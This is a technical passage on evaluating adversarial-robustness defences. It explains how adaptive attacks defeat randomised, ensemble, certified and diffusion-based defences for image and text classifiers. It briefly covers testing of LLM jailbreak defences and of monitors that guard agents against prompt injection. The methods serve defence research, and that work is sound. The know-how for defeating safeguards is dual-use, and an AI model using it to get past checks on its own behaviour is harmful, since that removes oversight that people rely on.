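E is the average over all possible draws. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT) because its inventors used it for random transformations of an image. An attacker who sees only scores can average the scores in the same way.

Suppose deleting a word lowers a classifier's score by 0.02, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every reading. If an attacker reads the score once before the deletion and once after, the difference has noise of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. This is more than three times the effect, and the attacker gets its direction right only 61% of the time. If the attacker takes 50 readings on each side, each average has noise of 0.05/√50, or about 0.007, and the difference has noise of 0.01. The effect is now twice the noise, and the attacker gets the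 direction right about 98% of the time.

More generally, to make an effect of size d stand out by k standard deviations against noise σ, the attacker needs

n = 2 · (kσ/d)²

readings on each side. If the defender doubles the noise to 0.10, the attacker needs 200 readings instead of 50. The cost goes up, but the weakness is still there, and the extra noise will eventually hurt accuracy on ordinary texts too.

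The extra queries can still decide the outcome of a benchmark. To rank every word in a 50-word text this way, the attacker needs 50 readings of the original and 50 for each deletion, or 2,550 queries. The cap in the 2021 benchmark would be 2,500, so the attacker would run out before replacing a single word. A more careful attacker could take a few readings for every word and use the remaining queries on the most promising words, and someone with a copy of the model has no cap. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluators should not limit an attacker's computing power artificially. A cap on queries makes more sense when the target is an online service that charges for each request or blocks heavy users, but researchers who propose a defence should then state that their claim depends on the cap.

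Averaging also helps to show why a random defence works. If the denoiser had reduced the effect of deleting the word from 0.02 to 0.002, the attacker would need 5,000 readings with the word and 5,000 without it, and would learn that the word hardly matters. That robustness would be real, because more readings could not remove it.

These are four of the 2018 results for which Athalye and colleagues give before-and-after figures. Each attack used one or both techniques.

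| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Reported accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | No useful derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from surviving pixels or clean patches | No useful derivative, random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which purifies the image | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

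"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defence, tested an attack that averaged over a small, fixed set of patterns and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step, which avoids overfitting to a fixed set.

What the attacker averages also matters. Mixup Inference blends an image with random images from other classes and averages the classifier's scores over 15 blends. The original evaluation averaged the altered images from several separate attacks, which left about 57% accuracy. Each of those attacks had followed a poor gradient, and averaging the results could not correct that. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through all the blends at every step and cut accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

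### The thirteen defences of 2020

Adaptive tests became normal after the 2018 results. Tramèr and colleagues say that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They wanted to know whether this had made published defences more reliable, so they chose thirteen from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They picked each defence to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen whatever the outcome.

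Four of the defences were designed to detect adversarial inputs: *The Odds are Odd*, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, and Temporal Dependency, which works on speech. ME-Net, Mixup Inference and a method that compresses images with a Fourier transform alter the input. Ensemble Diversity, Error Correcting Codes and EMPIR combine several models. The remaining three change the network or its training: k-Winners Take All, a training loss called Max-Mahalanobis, and a classifier built from generative models.

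For each defence, the team read the paper and the source code, wrote down why it might fail, and built an attack to test that guess. They weakened all thirteen defences without needing new techniques, and the original authors confirmed the result in twelve cases. Most of the defences added little or no robustness.

Much of their advice is to keep the attack simple. An attacker should start with something close to ordinary gradient descent, since it is easier to find out why a simple attack has failed. The gradient should run through the whole defence where possible, but if the defence is complicated, the attacker should check whether one or two parts largely determine its output. The classifier built from generative models combined four terms into each score, and Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of them differed much between labels. They brought accuracy below 5% by attacking that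 term alone.

The attacker also needs an objective, which is a number for the search to maximise. A good objective rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training has one detector for each label, and in one version the highest detector score decides the label. The paper's own attack used the highest score among the wrong labels as its objective. But a search can increase that score by raising every score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time and maximised the lead of its score over the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

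If the gradient is poor, another way of searching may work better. k-Winners Take All deliberately makes gradients useless by setting all but the largest values in each layer to zero. The team averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image. This reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 50% to 0.16%, even when it was combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same kind of network, but here the model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

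### How one adaptive test missed the weakness

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) starts from the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. The defence adds random noise δ to an image and observes how the classifier's raw scores change. Let z_y be the score of the predicted label y and z_i the score of another label i. For every i, the defence computes how much the lead of y shrinks:

fall in lead = [ z_y(x) − z_i(x) ] − average over δ of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ) ]

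The defence rejects the image if the fall is above a threshold. The authors reported that this caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They knew the noise might confuse an attacker, so they also tested PGD with averaging over the noise. This attack was more effective than PGD alone but still had a low success rate.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the threshold is 3.

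| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Example with the smallest change that works | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| PGD example, averaged over noise | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Example that copies an ordinary photograph's scores | 8 | 7 | 1 |

PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so that label's lead becomes abnormally large and can fall a long way when noise is added. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops at the boundary between two labels, where a little noise restores the correct one. Averaging over the noise makes the wrong label more stable but does not reduce the excessive confidence. The authors had adapted their attack to the defence's randomness but kept an objective that produced the pattern the defence was designed to detect.

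Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They picked an ordinary photograph xₜ of another class and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

so that the classifier's scores for x′ would look like those for a normal image. This always fooled the classifier, and the defence caught only 17% of the examples. When they also averaged this new objective over the noise, it caught none. The result may not carry over to every classifier, because it is hard to copy another image's scores on a model that has had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues leave that combination as an open question.

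### When a failed attack counts as evidence

*The Odds are Odd* reported an adaptive attack that mostly failed, but the 2020 results showed that its defence was worthless against a better one. Any defence that survives an attack could have the same weakness, since there is always another attack to try. A defender has to show that no attack works, even though an attacker needs only one that does. Tramèr and colleagues also give what they call an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which says that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

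Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the answer, fully avoids the problem. Carlini and colleagues prefer certificates where they are available. But a certificate covers only the inputs that someone has checked, and in 2019 the best certified defences guaranteed much less robustness than the best uncertified ones appeared to have.

Without a proof, an evaluator can at least check that the attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues provide a long checklist, which includes the warning signs from 2018. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack more successful, the search had not finished. The same attack should succeed on an undefended model, and on a randomised defence once the evaluator fixes the random draw. Carlini and colleagues call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it without thinking about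 the particular defence. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) turned part of this work into six automatic measurements, each with a suggested fix.

Tramèr and colleagues used similar reasoning to decide when to stop attacking Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, which still had some accuracy left. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients. Their attack was also simple, so a hidden bug was less likely. Doubling the steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This evidence doesn't prove that the defence's true accuracy under attack is 37%, but it makes a large further drop unlikely.

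In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues went further by planting weaknesses for the attack to find. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A critic can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false. Likewise, a reader should be able to reject an evaluation without breaking the defence.

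Their test works as follows:

1. Take an image and generate random variants of it, some well inside the set of permitted changes and some on its edge.
2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to give the image and the inner variants one label and the edge variants another.
3. Every edge variant is now an adversarial example for the image, because it is a permitted change that gets a different label.
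4. Run the original attack on the modified model and count how often it finds an adversarial example. A sound attack should almost always succeed.

The test also includes a random search. If it does about as well as the attack, either the planted examples were too easy to find or the attack is poor.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen defences, all of which later proved weak, and flagged eleven. In one evaluation, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The team found in the code that part of the model was changing its behaviour during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector that the original attack had not targeted. An attack on both the classifier and the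 detector cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was sound, but it tried to move the model away from the label it predicted instead of the correct label. On images the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the modified model classifies every image correctly before the attack. Planted examples may also be easier to find than natural ones, so passing the test is a minimum requirement.

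The objection is therefore right that a failed attack never proves a defence robust, but some failures are better evidence than others. An attack's failure on the real model is decent evidence of robustness if the same attack finds 99% of the weaknesses that someone has planted, and almost no evidence if it misses 96% of them.

An evaluator could try this on DiffuseDef without new theory by keeping the encoder and the diffusion layer, choosing a few permitted rewordings of a news item, and training a new classifier layer to label them differently from the original. If TextFooler then failed to find those rewordings because of the noise, the 84.5% accuracy on AG News would be better evidence of TextFooler's limits than of the defence's robustness. The evaluator would have to make sure the new layer separated the texts reliably despite the noise.

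### Evaluation standards since 2024

Some defence papers still fail the basic checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, an image defence that failed after a single line of code was corrected. In Sabre's original evaluation, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under a single gradient step, the first warning sign on the 2018 list. The evaluation included no adaptive or gradient-free attacks.

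Automated testing has become more common, partly because it is hard to misuse. AutoAttack, for example, is a fixed package of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and then uses AutoAttack to measure robustness. This is reasonable for an ordinary network, but AutoAttack is not designed to adapt to a particular defence. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences from 2020, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AttackBench, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), compares implementations of gradient-based attacks to find those that best reveal a model's worst case. The paper argues that this matters legally because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a weak test could make a fragile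 system appear to meet them.

The distinction between informed and uninformed attackers has spread to neighbouring fields. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys methods that protect pictures by adding faint signals to them, for instance to stop people misusing them with an AI model. The attacker here is the person who wants to remove the protection, and they act after it has been applied. The survey grades the evidence for each method by whether its authors tested it on a fixed system, under routine operations such as compression, or against someone deliberately trying to defeat it. It reports that claims fail most often in the last kind of test.

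Large language models make adaptive testing harder. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that wrong labels are easy to count, while people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Attackers can also write almost anything, and gradients don't reliably lead them to the best prompt. The team recommends studying smaller, precisely defined problems alongside the real ones. Text classifiers fall in between, because testers can easily check whether a label has changed but have more trouble checking whether the text has kept its meaning.

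*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences for language models, asks authors to release defences that people can easily query, since human attackers often do better than automated ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a full protocol for testing defences that check an AI agent's actions to guard against instructions hidden in the material it reads. The attacker knows the defence's rules and optimises against them. Evaluators report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, and how often it has to ask a person for approval. The protocol specifies in advance that a success rate near zero under a strong, optimised attack would support these defences, and that a high one would mean their published scores do not measure security.

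## How attacks are built against ensembles

People combine several weak defences in the hope that an input that gets past one will fail against the others. It often does when the attacker has targeted a single model. An adaptive attacker instead looks for one change to the input that works against every member of the ensemble at once, which is easier the more weaknesses the members share.

### Three linear classifiers

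Three classifiers might each compute a score from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answer "positive" when the score is above zero. The first uses x₁ as its score, the second uses x₂ and the third uses x₁ + x₂. The defender averages the three scores. At (1, 1) the scores are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3 and the ensemble answers "positive".

An attacker who looks only at the first classifier lowers x₁ from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. The first score is then zero, but the other two are both 1, so the average is still 2/3. To bring the average to zero by lowering x₁ alone, the attacker would have to move a distance of 2.

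An attacker who targets the whole ensemble can lower its average score, ⅔(x₁ + x₂), fastest by decreasing x₁ and x₂ equally. The average then reaches zero at (0, 0), a distance of √2, or about 1.41, from (1, 1). Beating the third classifier alone requires moving the same distance, so the ensemble is exactly as hard to beat as its strongest member. A majority vote would not help the defender, because all three scores reach zero at the same point.

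Other ensembles are harder to beat than any of their members, as their builders hope, because a change that lowers one member's score can raise another's. Suppose one classifier computes x₁ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and the input is (1, 2), so both scores are 1. An attacker can bring the first score to zero by moving the input a distance of 1, and the second by moving it about 0.71. But lowering x₁ reduces the first score and raises the second by the same amount, so their average, x₂/2, doesn't change. To bring the average to zero, the attacker has to move the input a distance of 2.

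### One loss for the whole ensemble

Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker can still add up the members' losses and follow the gradient of the sum. In their 2017 study, He and colleagues searched for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

The first term is the squared distance from the original image x. Fⱼ is the j-th member, y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J is a penalty that shrinks as that member comes closer to outputting y*. The constant c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept to fool the members.

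Some ensembles also include detectors, which reject inputs that look altered. He and colleagues handled these by giving the classifier one extra label that means "rejected". Each detector raises an alarm when its output is above zero, and D(x) is the highest output of any detector. The extra label gets the score

(D(x) + 1) × (highest ordinary score)

If the highest ordinary score is 6 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra label scores 9 and the system rejects the image. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra label scores 3 and the system keeps the ordinary label. An attacker who gets this combined classifier to choose a wrong ordinary label therefore also evades all the detectors.

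The attack also depends on how the defender combines the outputs. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and the correct label leads the wrong one by 2 points in four of them. If the defender averages the scores, the attacker can push the lead in the fifth member to −10, which makes the average lead −0.4 and the ensemble's answer wrong. Under a majority vote, the correct label would still win four to one, and the attacker would have to fool three members.

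When an ensemble votes, a small change to the input usually leaves every vote as it was. The vote count therefore has no useful gradient, which alone can make a defence look strong. An attacker with white-box access can instead follow the gradient of the members' summed scores. It makes sense to drop each member from the sum once it gives the wrong label, so that the attack concentrates on members that are still right. DiffuseDef does not present this obstacle to a white-box attacker, because it averages its ten hidden states before classifying them.

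### The 2017 study

He et al. tested three ensembles. Two came from other papers and combined parts chosen to complement each other. The team built the third from detectors that other researchers had designed separately.

Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels, and on a copy smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It rejects the image if the three sets of scores differ too much. Its designers expected the colour reduction to remove small changes to many pixels and the smoothing to remove large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% detection accuracy against two static attacks.

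He et al. first beat each part of the detector separately, then the whole detector. To beat the whole detector, they followed gradients through the original and smoothed copies of the image. They left out the colour-reduced copy because rounding removes its gradient, but included it when they checked whether an image would pass the detector.

The second ensemble, called specialists+1, classifies handwritten digits. For each digit, one specialist is trained only on the digits it is most often mistaken for under attack, and another is trained on the rest. A generalist is trained on all ten. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a label agree on it, the system accepts that label with full confidence. It treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. The attackers picked a wrong digit at random, then put all the relevant classifiers into the joint loss and got them to agree on that digit.

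The third ensemble rejects an image if any of three detectors flags it. The table gives the average distortion in each test, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Images | Distortion without the defence | Distortion with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
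| Feature squeezing, complete | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Colour reduction | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Smoothing | Digits | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Feature squeezing, complete | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Specialists+1 | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and specialists+1 succeeded on every image, though each test used at most 100 images. Most of the defences made the attacker change the images more. Colour reduction more than quadrupled the distortion on CIFAR-10, to a distance of 0.945, but spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, that changes each value by only about 4 brightness levels out of 255. On the digits, fooling the complete feature squeezing system took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone, so adding a second part helped somewhat.

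On CIFAR-10, the attack on the complete detector needed less distortion than the attack on colour reduction alone, which needed 0.945. This looks impossible, because an image that gets past the complete detector will nearly always get past colour reduction too. The 0.945 was probably higher than necessary, because the search against colour reduction relied on chance to find images that survived the rounding. Every figure in the last column is only an upper limit on the distortion a better attacker would need.

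The figure for specialists+1 is 81% higher than the undefended figure, but this probably overstates the protection. The attack on the ensemble aimed for a particular wrong digit, while the undefended figure seems to come from attacks that accepted any wrong digit, which is easier.

He and colleagues also tested whether the three detectors shared weaknesses by building images to beat one detector and trying them on the others. The detector by Feinman and colleagues missed 96% and 92% of the images built against the other two. Those two missed only 21% and 18% of the images built against Feinman's, so the detectors were far from identical. But adding Feinman's detector to either of the others would have stopped very few attacks, even if the attacker didn't know about it.

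The study covers three ensembles, all for images, with few kinds of component. It shows that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one, but not that every ensemble must fail.

### Larger and more diverse ensembles

In reply, some researchers argued that earlier ensembles had been too small and too uniform. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) used ensembles of 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. Each member applies its own fixed transformation, such as rotating, compressing or denoising the image, and uses a classifier trained on images transformed that way. An attacker's changes might survive rotation but not compression, so the team expected a varied set to resist more attacks.

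Averaging the ensemble's members worked well against attackers who knew only the undefended model. In one test on CIFAR-100, the average of all 22 members misclassified 35% of the adversarial examples, compared with 52% for a member picked at random and 50% for a model with adversarial training.

Meng and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge, which many papers of the time did not do. Their main attack takes a gradient step against one member, checks which members now give a wrong label, and repeats the process with one that is still right. Against a majority vote of the 22 members, it succeeded on 7.4% of images when the team allowed little distortion and on 71.8% when it allowed the most. The strongest examples took 34 seconds each to build, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model.

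This attack was weaker than one using a joint loss would have been, because it targets one member at a time and never checks whether the members it fooled earlier are still wrong. The paper's other white-box attack combined the members but averaged over random rotations, shifts and noise. ATHENA's transformations are fixed, so that attack was designed to withstand changes the defence does not make. ATHENA's accuracy against a well-designed attack is probably lower than in either test, and 34 seconds of computing is a small obstacle for a motivated attacker.

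Meng and colleagues point out that the successful images were heavily distorted, and that adding a detector caught 89.8% of the strongest ones on the digits. But they used Feinman's detector, which in 2017 missed over 90% of the images built against the other two detectors. Their attack also did not try to evade the detector, whereas an adaptive attacker would have added it to the loss.

There seems to be no independent adaptive test of ATHENA, so the best evidence comes from similar ensembles. Tramèr and colleagues picked three for their 2020 study because they looked like the strongest of their kind. One of them, Ensemble Diversity, trains its members together to minimise

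Σₘ CE(fₘ(x), y) − α · H(f(x)) − β · V²

CE is the usual training loss of each member fₘ, and H is the entropy of their combined output f, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. V is a volume that grows when the members disagree about the wrong labels. For example, three members might all label a photograph of a cat "cat", but one might rank "dog" second, another "ship" and the third "lorry". The constants α and β set the weights of the two extra terms.

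This ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 10% when Tramèr and colleagues ran ordinary PGD with more and larger steps. Its members disagreed about the wrong labels, but the training objective does not require their gradients to point in different directions, so an attacker could still find changes that fooled them together.

Diversity may help more against attackers who build their examples on a substitute model than against those who have the ensemble itself. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that substitute-based attacks assume that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the target, and that training members to differ could make this less likely. An attacker who has the ensemble doesn't need that assumption. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) argues for diverse ensembles but concedes that a fixed one is "just another target model" for someone who can attack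 it directly. It therefore proposes adding new members from time to time, which forces an attacker to repeat the work, though examples built against the old members may still succeed.

Later theory gives diversity some support but also leaves the worst case open. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) discusses a result in which the expected loss over the region of permitted changes is at most the ensemble's measured loss minus its diversity. More diversity can therefore lower the expected loss, although too much raises the measured loss. But an adaptive attacker looks for the worst point in the region, where the loss can be high even if the average is low. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) observes that earlier work on diverse ensembles had tested them with existing attacks and proved nothing about their worst case.

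### Text ensembles that vote over random copies

Most text ensembles run one model on many random copies of the text. Three such defences differ mainly in how they make the copies.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes copies of a text, replacing each word at random with one from a list of up to 100 words linked to it by chains of synonyms. It then classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Ye, Gong and Liu ran the TextFooler attack on an undefended BERT, cutting its accuracy on film reviews from 91% to 20.1%, but did not run any attack on SAFER itself. They relied instead on a certificate, which guarantees the correct answer for 87.35% of the reviews, whatever substitutions an attacker makes from a given table of synonyms.

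RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) train a classifier on texts with, for example, 90% of the words hidden, then take a vote over its predictions on many randomly masked copies of the input. A copy that hides the attacker's words cannot be affected by them. They tested RanMASK against TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. On AG News, using RoBERTa, the voting version with 90% masking had accuracies of 55.1%, 41.1% and 57.5% under these attacks, respectively.

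Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, make altered copies of a text by mixing each word's vector with those of its synonyms. The mix uses random weights that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The classifier scores 16 of these copies, and the defence averages the results, giving more weight to confident ones. The team tested the defence with two older attacks: PWWS, which replaces words one after another, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most successful.

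Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler ensemble that swaps in random synonyms, much as SAFER does. The results show how much can depend on the choice of attack. These are accuracies for BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Defence | Under PWWS | Under the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 19.9% |
| Random synonyms | 72.7% | 27.0% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 71.7% | 61.6% |

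The simple ensemble looks slightly better than the more elaborate one under PWWS, but it does much worse under the genetic algorithm, which was not designed for either defence. Even so, most of the protection in the Dirichlet defence comes from training. In tests on film reviews with the genetic algorithm, classifying a single copy instead of 16 lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while training on a narrower range of mixed vectors lowered it by 45 points.

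Voting also makes a defence look more robust than it is, a problem noted in the 2021 benchmark. Zeng and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT versions of SAFER and RanMASK for AG News, combining the copies' outputs either by averaging their raw scores or by counting votes.

| Defence | Accuracy with averaged scores | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% |
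| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% |

With only 5% of the words masked, the copies are nearly identical and nearly all produce the same vote, so TextFooler gets little information to guide its search. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's accuracy to drop sharply against an attack that changes several words at a time. They recommend averaging scores for research and voting for real use. Voting is a sound choice only against attackers who see just the votes and do not adapt to them.

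Neither team reports an attack that averages over the random copies or uses a joint loss across them. Later tests by others point to weaknesses. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), which introduced RSMI, a randomly masked model did best with a single copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies rose. The paper attributes most of the model's robustness to randomness confusing the attacker. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK with MAYA, another attack not designed for RanMASK. MAYA can rephrase parts of a sentence as well as swap words, and it reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%.

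### Why a certificate holds against any attacker

A certificate for RanMASK comes from counting. Take a text of 40 words. The defence keeps 4 at random and hides the other 36, and an attacker has altered 2 words. The chance that a copy hides the first altered word is 36/40. If it does, 35 of the remaining 39 words are also hidden, so the chance that it hides the second too is 35/39. A copy therefore contains at least one altered word with probability

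Δ = 1 − (36/40) × (35/39) ≈ 0.192

Now imagine masking the original and the altered text in the same places. In about 80.8% of cases the two copies are identical, because both altered words are hidden, and the classifier gives them the same label. The attacker can influence only the other 19.2%. If the correct label wins a share p of all possible copies of the original, it must win at least p − 0.192 of the altered ones. It keeps a majority whenever

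p − 0.192 > 0.5, or p > 0.692

So a vote share of 70% is enough to guarantee the answer against every possible change to any two words.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, the source code and unlimited computing time, averages over a million copies, and chooses the two words perfectly. This is because the proof already assumes the worst outcome in every copy the attacker can affect. But the attacker must not know in advance which words each copy will keep. If the defender reused the same 100 masks for every text, an attacker could pick words that unusually many of the masks keep.

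Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition:

p − βΔ > 0.5

Here β is the share of correct votes among copies of the original text that keep at least one of the positions the attacker will alter. The inequality is valid because the attacker cannot take away votes the correct label did not have. Setting β = 1 gives the 69.2% threshold. But β depends on which words the attacker chooses, and the defender doesn't know that. The team estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found it very close to p, and used p in its place. The threshold then falls to 0.5/0.808, or about 61.9%.

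An attacker chooses deliberately which positions to alter. Suppose a text has two decisive words, every copy that keeps either of them gets the correct label, and 65% of all copies get the correct label. The published condition gives 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.192 = 0.525 and certifies the text. If altering those two words turned all the affected votes, which are 19.2% of the total, the correct label's share would fall to 0.65 − 0.192 = 0.458, and it would lose in a task with two labels. For shares between 61.9% and 69.2%, the published certificate therefore depends on an assumption that an adaptive attacker may be able to violate.

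This matters for the paper's best-known result, that RanMASK certifies over half of AG News texts against any change to five words. For a text of average length (43 words), five changes give Δ ≈ 0.40. The published condition then requires about 84% of the votes, while the safe one requires about 90%. Under the safe condition, RanMASK may certify half the texts only against changes to fewer than five words.

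There is also some sampling error. RanMASK classifies 5,000 random copies and calculates a lower limit for p that holds with 95% confidence. To certify the example text under the safe condition, the correct label would need about 3,515 of the 5,000 votes, or 70.3%. The guarantee concerns the vote over all possible copies, so a deployed system that used only 100 could still choose the wrong label by chance, especially if an attacker had brought the correct label's true share close to one half.

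SAFER's certificate applies the same idea to synonyms. If a word and its synonym have 95 of their 100 possible replacements in common, swapping one for the other can affect at most 5% of the random draws. When an attacker swaps two such words, no label's vote share can move by more than

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

The correct label could lose that much and its nearest rival could gain as much, so the correct label's lead must be more than twice this amount, or 19.5 percentage points. For many words the overlap is complete, because all the words in a group of fewer than 100 linked synonyms have the same replacements. Swapping words within such a group changes nothing, which is how SAFER can certify a review even when the attacker may replace every word.

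### The limits of certificates

A certificate covers only the changes its proof assumes. SAFER's proof requires the defender to know the attacker's synonym table. BERT-Attack generates substitutes from context, so they can easily fall outside any such table, and misspelt words usually do too. RanMASK drops this requirement and covers any replacement or misspelling, but its theorem compares texts with the same number of words, so it does not cover added or deleted words, or TextBugger's trick of splitting a word with a space.

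A guarantee can also be too broad. RanMASK's bound doesn't depend on what words mean, so a certificate for changes to two words also covers changing "good" to "bad" and "love" to "hate", even when the answer ought to change. This is a bigger problem for short reviews, where one or two words may express the whole opinion, than for classifying news by topic, where many words indicate the subject.

Accuracy falls in the same pattern. On AG News, RanMASK labels 96.2% of clean texts correctly with 40% of the words masked, and half the texts are certified against changes to one word. With 90% masked, that rises to five words, but clean accuracy falls to 91.1%. On short film reviews, going from one certified word to two lowers clean accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%, and with 90% masked Zeng and colleagues could not train a working classifier. SAFER has a similar trade-off. In tests on film reviews with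 a smaller network, lists of 100 replacements gave 88.1% clean and 81.2% certified accuracy, while lists of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9%, though the two earlier methods it replaced certified 14.0% and 12.4%.

Certificates also take a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to classify each text and 5,000 to certify it, but cut the number to 100 to save time when they tested attacks. Texts that fail to get a certificate are unprotected, and an attacker with a copy of the model can find them by running the same calculation.

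Later work has extended the method but not removed these limits. *MaskPure* (2024) has a language model fill in the hidden words before classification. With 10% of the words masked, it certifies half of AG News texts against a change to one word, while RanMASK needs 40% masking to do the same. Its highest reported figure is still only two words. It also uses p in place of β, so its certificates share RanMASK's assumption. *RobustMask* (December 2025) applied random masking to search systems, where an attacker edits a document to change its rank.

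## How attacks are built against denoisers

To defeat a denoiser, an attacker needs a change to the input that still causes an error after denoising. The direct way to find one is to follow the gradient back through both the classifier and the denoiser. Researchers have done this repeatedly for images, mostly against DiffPure, but apparently never for text. DiffPure's reported accuracy under attack fell from about 70% to about 46% as researchers found better ways to compute the gradient.

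### DiffPure

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed DiffPure as a way to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The defence first adds noise to the pixels, using the same formula that DiffuseDef applies to hidden states. It then runs a diffusion model backwards to remove noise a little at a time. The classifier does not need retraining, and the diffusion model trains only on clean images.

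The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, so that the diffusion model restores the picture without that change. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise for 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With a common noise schedule, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range, the largest change is 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Much more noise would destroy the object in the picture as well as the attacker's change.

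Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also give an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. That limit is the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise. Because the limit is never smaller than the change itself, it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original, and the case for DiffPure rested on experiments.

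In those experiments, Nie and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, averaging over 20 draws of the noise. They also followed the gradient through the denoising process, which earlier work on purifiers had avoided. This was a serious adaptive test by the standards of 2022. DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design without extra training data.

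### Why the gradient is hard to compute

A backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. DiffPure calls a large network about 100 times to purify one image, so a simple implementation has to keep the internal values of every call in memory. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that such an implementation could not handle even 30 steps on a large graphics card.

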